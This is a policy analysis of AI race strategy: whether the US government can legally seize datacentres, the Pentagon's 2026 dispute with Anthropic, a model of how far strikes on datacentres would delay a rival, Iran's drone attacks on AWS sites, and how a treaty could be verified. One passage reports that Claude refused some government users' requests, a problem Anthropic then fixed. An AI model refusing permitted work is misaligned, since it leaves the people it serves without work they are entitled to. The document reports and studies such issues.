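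Plan B gives even more power to one person, the president, who controls all American AI through the Project from early on, mainly to keep any rival from getting ahead. Alignment researchers work inside the Project, but their deadline depends on the campaign against China. RAND's published takeaways, by contrast, describe investment, energy and data for companies, and do not mention taking chips from one company to give to another. The American company in that exercise asks for support, so help is the natural thing to discuss.

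Marsh considers a law permitting compute consolidation one of the riskier ways to prepare for AGI. The law would improve the United States' prospects if talks failed, which might make China more willing to agree. But it would also alarm China and make racing more attractive to the United States. Marsh thinks the law would help most if China were the reluctant party. It could make agreement less likely if both governments already wanted a deal, or if only China did, as in *AI 2027*.

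Plan A avoids consolidation by leaving AI in the hands of many companies. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that this was realistic. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would take over the companies rather than sign a treaty that left them in private hands, and that voters who disliked the companies would welcome the takeover. The argument is more convincing as a prediction about politics than as a case that a takeover is necessary, because inspectors need access to chips and the power to stop forbidden work, and a government can require both without owning the companies.

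The seizure in *AI 2027* is also unusually easy. The heads of the trailing companies accept nominal payments for their compute and do not sue, in return for places in the new leadership. If one had refused and won a court order, OpenBrain would have had to wait for chips while DeepCent caught up.

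## Whether a government can take control of datacentres

A president who wanted to move other companies' chips to one project, as in *AI 2027*, would need a law that allowed it and would probably have to defend the order in court. People use "nationalisation" for several measures that American law treats very differently: requiring companies to serve the government first, demanding information, taking chips or a model, and becoming an owner.

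### What American law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in the first months of the Korean War. The act had seven parts, called titles, and Congress renewed only three of them in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog.

| Title | Power | After 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Kept |
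| II | Requisition property | Lapsed |
| III | Pay companies to expand production | Kept |
| IV | Cap prices and wages | Lapsed |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed |
| VI | Control consumer and property loans | Lapsed |
| VII | General provisions, including the power to gather information | Kept |

Even the surviving titles need regular renewal. Most of their powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. They had already lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explained at the time that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during such a lapse.

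Under Title I, the president can require a company to fill a defence order before any other. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this "queue-jumping", because the government buys the same product as everyone else but gets it first. Agencies do this routinely, including for software. A government could use the same power to rent a cloud company's chips ahead of its commercial customers. That might give a favoured project a great deal of compute without changing who owns the chips.

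Title VII lets the government demand information. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to order developers to report on their training, safety tests and large compute clusters, but President Trump later rescinded the order. His administration has relied on cooperation instead. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Officials need to know where chips are before they can do anything else with them, although disclosure alone does not move any chips.

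A forced transfer is much harder to justify. Title I lets the president make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities". During the Korean War, the government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. The power has barely been used since, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites. A president might use it to send newly made chips to one developer, or to reserve time in another company's datacentre. A permanent transfer of installed chips would look more like requisition, a power Congress let lapse, and a court could take the lapse as a sign that allocation does not cover such a transfer. Judges are also sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court used this reasoning to strike down most of Trump's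 emergency tariffs.

Congress may narrow the power further. A 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would stop a president from controlling the general distribution of any material in the civilian market for more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. It would also renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

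Emergency economic powers would be of limited use for taking control of datacentres. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. A president could use it to stop a Chinese company renting American chips, but not to take an American company's datacentre and give it to a competitor. How the act applies to joint ventures is less clear. Chen notes in *The Big AI State* that the Stargate project involves Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati firm MGX. Government lawyers might therefore argue that the act covers it. But the act allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part.

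The steel seizure case would be an obstacle for a president who acted without a statute. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the government to seize most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Title II was still in force, but the government considered its procedure too slow. Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not take the mills without authority from Congress. Justice Robert Jackson added that a president's power is greatest with Congress's support and weakest against its will, and later courts have relied heavily on his reasoning. A few older laws permit seizure. For example, the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets a president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", and a datacentre mostly supplies a service.

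If Congress authorised a seizure, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion, not counting the buildings, the power contracts and the lost business. A model is harder to price. The company would keep its own copy of the weights, but a secret loses value once others have it. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can be property.

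Taking ownership is simplest when the company agrees. The government already has a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June Trump expressed interest in stakes in the leading AI developers, according to The Cairo Review. A minority stake would give the government a share of the profits and some influence, but not control of the chips. Full public ownership would almost certainly take an act of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a partial precedent. It made the government the owner of all fissile material in the country, but the government had built that industry itself during the war, so it had few private owners to pay or persuade.

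### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI company. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

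On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly defence), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Rozenshtein pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national defence and the other that it was essential to it.

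Whether the act would have worked depends on what counts as a new product. By default, a company can refuse a priority order for something it does not supply. The government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could argue that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation slightly favoured the government.

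An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been weaker legally, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It would also have raised a free speech question. No court has settled whether a developer's choices in training a model are a form of expression, but if they are, the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. In a comparable case a decade earlier, a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act. An expert told Courthouse News that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to compel a product that the company considered unsafe.

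The Pentagon never put its argument to a judge. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February, and the next day the administration apparently dropped the idea in favour of designating the company a supply chain risk, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Formal letters dated 3 March followed. The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) that no American company had received this designation before.

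The Pentagon's conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, a senior official emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos model.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

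| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Law | Defence procurement statute on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The risk | Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it | Restrictions trained into Claude might make it refuse a task during an operation |
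| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic got no proper hearing beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

Some of the rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the laws define the risk differently and a model can refuse a task without its maker intervening. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had already refused some requests from government users. The district court had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile because both courts were judging the motive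 for the same campaign against the company.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to use another supplier, which the district court agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the 2018 act when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

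Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), though the government was expected to appeal.

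The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is only indirect evidence about datacentres, because nobody took any chips. The government seriously harmed the company using little more than its power as a customer, and Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon still did not get the unrestricted model it had asked for.

### How Beijing directs companies and chips

Beijing can get much of what it wants from Chinese developers without owning them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials decide which models companies may release, review their security, set rules on data and influence who gets state-backed compute. The Communist Party also has its own channels into companies. A developer that ignored official guidance could wait months for approval of its next model, so officials may rarely need to issue a formal order.

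The Chinese agency that supervises the largest state-owned companies has pushed them to invest more in compute. The 15th Five-Year Plan provides for the government to buy and lease computing services, and for a national system to monitor compute and direct work to it. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civilian property in a war or similar emergency, with compensation.

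Beijing's main difficulty is using this authority without damaging the companies. Leading Chinese developers depend on open research, paying customers and engineers who could work elsewhere. If a takeover drove away the best researchers, the developer could fall behind even with priority access to the state's chips. Chinese policy documents promise better pay for researchers and easier movement between companies and institutes, which shows some awareness of this risk. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

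Beijing also has less control over datacentres abroad. It can order Alibaba to stop renting chips in Southeast Asia, but it cannot seize the chips, because the datacentre's owner and the host government control the building. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider tougher measures if developers come to rely on offshore compute in ways it finds unacceptable. A serious accident, a crisis over Taiwan, an American breakthrough, or a developer that became indispensable and still resisted guidance could also prompt such measures. Even then, the Cairo Review expects Beijing to begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access to models and control over who gets compute.

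### What government control could achieve

**Security** is the argument that Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the American consultancy Gladstone AI, make in most detail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so much of its work was being stolen.

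Harris and Harris think China could wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, sabotage the original and finish the work at home. On this view, the United States has no lead until it has secured its developers. They also note that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so Beijing may know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does.

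Many of the report's sources are anonymous and parts of it are redacted, so readers cannot check its strongest claims. Public cases support more modest claims. For example, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and Chinese state hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data.

If Harris and Harris are right, though, seizing existing datacentres would solve little, because the government would take on their security weaknesses too. They say the buildings are full of Chinese-made components that could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and they want a new site designed to be secure from the start. Some of the equipment would take years to replace. A government could also demand better security now, through contracts or regulation, and Harris and Harris recommend several steps that don't require a national project.

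A single project would also end the race between American companies, which is partly why Aschenbrenner wants one. It would save some chips too, because if five companies with equal numbers of chips all run the same experiment, four-fifths of the computing is redundant. But those companies also try different ideas, and a single project that backed the wrong one would have no other companies to learn from.

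If there were a single project, Congress and the public would in principle know whom to hold responsible for it. But the project would probably be secret, and legislators might learn less about it than they now learn from companies that publish safety tests and compete for customers.

Government control could also help enforce a treaty, which would make Washington responsible for every large American datacentre. The government could get much of the information it needs through Title VII of the Defense Production Act. But no surviving title of the act plainly lets a president order a company to stop a commercial training run, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. That law could cover datacentres that stayed in private hands.

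### What it could cost

The most serious objection to a takeover is that it would concentrate power. Harris and Harris recognise this and want safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But while the American nuclear system has strict checks against an unauthorised launch by a junior officer or a small group, the president alone can order a nuclear strike and needs nobody's agreement. A copy of that system would therefore leave the president's use of superintelligence unchecked. A stronger safeguard would require consent from someone the president could not dismiss, such as a court or a committee of Congress, and it would have to work quickly enough for a crisis.

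Government ownership might also remove a private company's power to refuse, as the dispute with Anthropic shows. The company refused to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, and the disagreement became public. If the government had owned the model, only its own staff, Congress or the courts could have objected, and they might never have heard of the plan. Hegseth's complaint that unelected executives should not have a veto over military operations also has force. Congress could address both concerns by writing rules for military AI into law, as Rozenshtein recommends.

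**Staff and investors** might leave after a government takeover. Researchers who joined a private company may not want to work under government secrecy, and many are foreign citizens who might not get clearance. Investors would also worry about future seizures. If they saw a one-in-five chance that the government would take a datacentre and pay half its value, their expected loss would be a tenth of its value. Some datacentres that the government hoped to control might then never be built. Nobody has nationalised a leading AI developer, so any estimate of these losses is a guess.

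A takeover could also be slow. Anthropic's lawsuits have already lasted almost nine months, longer than the average American lead over Chinese models. The government would not always have to wait for the courts to finish. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because the country was in an active military conflict. But the government might later have to return what it seized, as in 1952, when the mills went back to their owners within two months. If a project had already moved its staff and training runs into seized datacentres, it could lose far more time by handing them back than it had gained by taking them. New managers would also need time to learn each company's systems, just when the AI inside them was changing fastest.

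**Alarm abroad** could begin well before any formal seizure. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA, as proof that the US government will not let a company's values limit its use of AI. Some American analysts likewise assume that Chinese developers are effectively state projects. Each government can then justify tighter control by pointing to the other. Tighter US control could also make China's freely downloadable models more attractive to other countries.

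The US government might take control of datacentres to slow AI development, but to Beijing this would look much like preparation for a final sprint. Consolidation can also offset some of the damage from strikes on datacentres, which gives a frightened rival a reason to act before the consolidation is complete. Washington could reduce that fear by inviting Chinese inspectors to check that the chips were idle or doing permitted work, but it would have to arrange this before the takeover became public.

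## What attacks on datacentres would achieve

A physical attack on a rival's datacentres and chip supply would delay the rival's AI by roughly one to five years, according to a quantitative model published in July 2026. The model's author had noticed that critics of MAIM argued mostly about whether a state would dare to attack, and much less about what it would gain by attacking.

People who favour a treaty also need to know what attacks would achieve, because MIRI's draft agreement ultimately relies on its members to disrupt forbidden projects. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in TIME that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which quotes the line, points out that such plans assume an attack can forestall AI smarter than humans. Judging by the strike model, an attack on chips would only postpone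 it.

### The strike model

The author starts from a forecast in which nobody attacks. It takes the growth of world compute from a projection by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, and each country's share from Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the author expects the United States to close off some imports, smuggling and remote use. The author then uses a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how quickly that compute leads to better algorithms. This gives the date when a country would have enough effective compute to train a superintelligence, or some lesser system that the attacker wants to prevent.

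The author then removes chips from the forecast and calculates a new date. The difference is the delay.

| Level of attack | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50–90% of existing compute | Very short delay |
| Minimal | Chip production | Nearly ten times the delay at best, but mainly if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both, once | Not much more delay at best, but the attack still works at a later date |
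| Maximal | Both, then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

Repeated attacks work better because the losses multiply. If damaged factories make a tenth of the planned chips, and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of those, only 1 per cent of the planned chips are ever used. Each further loss slows research more than the one before, because a company drops its least useful experiments first and has to drop more important ones as it loses more chips.

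Even so, in the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Surviving chips can still run experiments, and an attack on hardware cannot undo what researchers have already learned.

### Why new chips soon replace the old ones

Losing 90 per cent of its chips would set a country back less than that figure suggests, because AI compute is growing so fast that most of the chips the country will own in two years do not exist yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months. The table is for a hypothetical country whose compute grows at that rate from 100 units. It shows how much compute the country would have after three kinds of attack and, in brackets, how far behind its original schedule it would be.

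| Months after attack | No attack | 90% of existing chips lost | 90% of new production lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 (23 months) | 100 (none) | 10 (23 months) |
| 7 | 200 | 110 (6 months) | 110 (6 months) | 20 (23 months) |
| 14 | 400 | 310 (3 months) | 130 (11 months) | 40 (23 months) |
| 21 | 800 | 710 (1 month) | 170 (16 months) | 80 (23 months) |

If the factories survive, they deliver 100 new units in the first seven months, as many as the country had before the attack. After 21 months the country is only about a month behind. If the attacker destroys the factories instead, the country loses nothing at first but falls further behind each month. Rebuilding would be slow because a chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

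The example also shows why an attack on production has to come early. Suppose developers need 200 units to train a superintelligence. Without an attack, they would have them in seven months. If an attack removed 90 per cent of new production, they would have them in about 24 months, a delay of 17. If they needed only 110 units, which they were due to have in one month, the same attack would delay them by six months.

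An attack does the most damage early, when governments have the least evidence that superintelligence is coming, and few leaders would risk a war over a forecast. By the time AI systems are powerful enough to convince them, most of the necessary chips are already in datacentres.

These figures count only chips, and better algorithms would shorten the delays. At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a country that lost 90 per cent of its chips and never replaced any would regain its old effective compute in a little over two years. Recovery would probably take longer, because researchers with a tenth of the chips would find new algorithms more slowly.

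### How an attack could strengthen its target

A government under attack could also give its surviving chips to its leading AI project. In the strike model, the leading company receives 90 per cent of the country's surviving compute and of any compute built afterwards, and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack.

The effect is so large because a leading company normally has only part of its country's compute and uses much of that to serve customers. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that a single company may own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's AI datacentre chips. The strike model assumes that, before any consolidation, the leader uses 37 per cent of its compute to serve customers. In the following example, the leading company starts with 25 of its country's 100 units of compute and uses 15 of them for research. The attack then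 destroys three-quarters of every company's chips.

| | Before the attack | After, without consolidation | After, with consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National compute | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Leading company's compute | 25 | 6.25 | 22.5 |
| Its compute for research | 15 | 3.75 | 22.5 |

The country has lost 75 units of compute, but its leading project has 50 per cent more research compute than before. On these figures, the attacker would have to destroy more than 83 per cent of the country's compute to leave the project with less than it started with.

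A milder attack could be worse for the attacker. The model's author imagines China blockading Taiwan to slow American AI, but the blockade frightens Washington into starting the national project China feared, which gives the leading American company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The 90 per cent figure is probably too high. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain ends up with only about 71 per cent of American compute. Chips in scattered buildings are harder to combine for one training run, though they can still run experiments and copies of AI researchers. Congress would probably have to authorise the transfer, and its approval would be easier to get after an attack. Much of the harm would fall on ordinary users, since hospitals, banks and software companies would lose AI services they had come to rely on.

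Consolidation also helps only a country that has not already consolidated. If the government in the example had moved 90 units to one project before the attack, losing three-quarters of them would leave the project with 22.5 and no other companies to draw on. CSIS expects China to centralise its compute even without an attack, to keep up with American developers. An American attack might therefore set back a Chinese project more than it does in the model. The US government would have more left to consolidate after an attack, because American compute is still divided among several companies.

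### The model's assumptions

The author assumes that the defender keeps to its building plans whatever happens. But investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure new datacentres once an enemy had shown it would bomb them. The government could pay instead, and would have good reason to if it thought its survival depended on AI, but this would take time. New chips also need buildings and electricity. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports an estimate that 60 per cent of the datacentre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May, mainly because of limited power supply. Both problems would make the delay longer than the model predicts.

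The model also includes only the loss of compute. A war between the United States and China would disrupt trade, scatter staff and divert money to the armed forces, all of which would slow AI research. But a war could remove the political obstacles to a crash programme.

The software estimates could be wrong in either direction, and METR's findings at Anthropic have since surprised the AI Futures Project. The loss of chips will matter less than the model suggests if AI systems can find better algorithms with few experiments, and more if they need many. The model's broad conclusion is more reliable than the number of years it gives, because that conclusion follows mainly from how fast the world is adding chips.

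The share of compute that an attack destroys is also the author's assumption. A multi-year delay would require hitting several dozen sites inside a nuclear power, which the author considers enormously difficult for the United States and almost infeasible for China. China would have more to destroy, and its forces are less able to fight far from home. It would also damage its own supply, since it relies heavily on American-designed chips. If the United States attacked China's datacentres in return, China could end up further behind than before.

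### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The one real case of a military attack on datacentres that can run AI took place on 1 March 2026, a few days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, and Iranian state media said the Guard had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

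The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. AWS divides its Emirati region into three zones so that if one fails the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that two of the three went offline. Banking and payments suffered outages, according to Kahn (2026), and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its app was unavailable because of a regional IT disruption. Iran hit AWS sites several more times during the war.

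Amazon's recovery forecasts worsened over the next six months. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company initially expected a "prolonged" recovery. At the end of April, Amazon said restoration would take several months. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the Emirati zones, and that customers had lost any data they had stored only there (Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026)). It was still working to restore the other two Emirati zones.

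Most customers had recovered by then because they had moved to AWS datacentres in other regions. Amazon also kept building. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and had announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks earlier. An attack can put a building out of use for more than half a year while the owner's total compute keeps growing, which fits the strike model's replacement logic.

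But the case is weak evidence about the effect of attacks on a frontier AI project. The sites mainly served ordinary business customers, and nobody has publicly reported that the attacks delayed the training of a leading model. Amazon's customers could also move because there was spare capacity elsewhere. A developer that lost a cluster of several hundred thousand chips might find no spare cluster of that size and have to take chips from other users.

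AWS customers who kept backups only in neighbouring zones learned that a war can disable several zones at once, as CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out. Some of them could not legally store copies abroad. An AI developer can protect its model more easily than a bank can protect its records, because the weights are a file that it can copy to a secure site in advance. Bombing the datacentre would then destroy the chips but leave the developer with its model.

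Owners may also respond by fortifying their datacentres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) says that reinforced or underground buildings and air defences are expensive, and may not reliably protect a site against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks. The Emirates was nevertheless considering underground datacentres by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues discourage heavy fortification because it might provoke an early strike.

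The case also does not show how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack. Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already at war with the United States, and the datacentres were in other countries.

### Delay and the risk of war

A delay of a year or two could still be valuable to an attacker that is behind. If the United States led China by seven months and an attack delayed it by a year, China would be five months ahead, provided the United States did not damage Chinese datacentres in return. The threat of an attack could therefore deter the leader even if an attack could not stop superintelligence for good. This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja, who want deterrence to hold off a race for some years while states negotiate. The model is a stronger objection to anyone who expects sabotage to prevent superintelligence for decades.

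Much of the danger comes from having to attack repeatedly. If each attack delayed a rival by two years and had a 10 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, a ten-year delay would take five attacks. The chance that at least one led to nuclear war would be about 41 per cent, if the risks were independent. Later attacks would probably be more dangerous, since the defender would have had time to prepare its retaliation.

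Time gained by an attack would also be less useful than the same time gained by an agreement. The defender would probably move its work to hidden, fortified sites under military control and concentrate on weapons that could defeat the attacker. Safety researchers would have less freedom to share results or ask for a pause. Suppose two years of research under an agreement would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, but two years after an attack would lower it by only five. If the attack had more than a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war as bad as that catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

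Nobody knows the chance of war, but there are good reasons to think it is not small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that the race could lead to confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. An attack on several dozen sites in a rival's homeland would be hard to present as a limited warning. The defender would have to decide how to respond while still assessing the damage, perhaps without knowing whether more missiles were coming.

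The attacker could also be wrong about what it was bombing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that mistakenly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacentre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The state fires missiles to carry out its threat, and so risks nuclear war without delaying the project.

One possibility raised in the strike model paper is that a third nuclear power with no large AI industry might threaten both American and Chinese projects in order to gain a place in the negotiations. It would have fewer datacentres of its own to lose, so neither the United States nor China could deter it by threatening to respond in kind.

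The author concludes that milder threats, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, might deter a project with less risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how much delay they would cause. Hackers also tend to lose a method once they use it, because the defender finds and fixes the flaw. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone.

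## Whether a treaty could be checked and what happens if it breaks

A treaty could provide more useful time than an attack, but only if each government could tell whether the other was complying. No single check would be enough, so most proposals combine several, and a government that fooled one group of inspectors would still have to fool the others. Inspectors would track where chips go, visit the datacentres that hold them, find out what the chips are computing and watch the people who do the research.

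### Four layers of checks

**Chip production and sales.** Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. To find older chips, they would start with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC and trace each batch to its current location. But the buyers named in those records may have resold the chips.

Smuggling gives some idea of how much the records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of them. Under a treaty, Chinese officials would help find such chips, unless Beijing itself was hiding them.

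**Datacentre inspection.** Other industries already have intrusive inspections. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which the other member has no right to refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

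AI companies have so far let outsiders in by invitation. METR let Anthropic cut material from its published study but kept the right to disclose the cuts and say whether its findings depended on them. Even people who saw all the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff.

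Unlike those evaluators, who would be checking a company that wanted them there, a treaty's inspectors would have to find what a hostile government was hiding while that government tried to keep them from learning anything else.

**Chip use.** Inspectors who can see the chips still need a way to find out what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, concludes that governments could verify what datacentres do within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in each datacentre and build another datacentre that both countries trusted. The hardware might record samples of a computation. The trusted datacentre could then repeat part of the declared work and tell inspectors only whether the results matched, so that neither country saw the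 other's models. Scott Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the necessary technology is one to two years away.

Dean and Larsen, who helped write Plan A, propose a simpler method based on company records in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Each company would log every job its chips do, including who ran it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took. It would then sort the jobs and disclose what share of its compute went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent under a slowdown.

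Dean and Larsen think this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to show whether a company had broadly kept its word, but a government that wanted to cheat could still do so on a large scale within that margin. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent would be 12 million.

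Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on research. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for watching organisations known to have the necessary skills, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher who exposed a secret state project would also need somewhere safe to live, so countries could offer asylum to the whole family. Inspectors could interview other researchers, perhaps with an official from their own country present, and could search offices with a warrant from an international judge.

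Some of the other measures are weaker. The CIA and the National Security Agency require lie-detector tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. AI could review a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

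Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Most of that reduction would come from people who obey the law. The law would probably deter fewer researchers on a secret government project, because they would be working for the state that was supposed to prosecute them. Scher therefore also wants national leaders to declare publicly that joining such a project is a serious offence, even under orders.

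A small group could do a surprising amount of research without attracting attention. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight.

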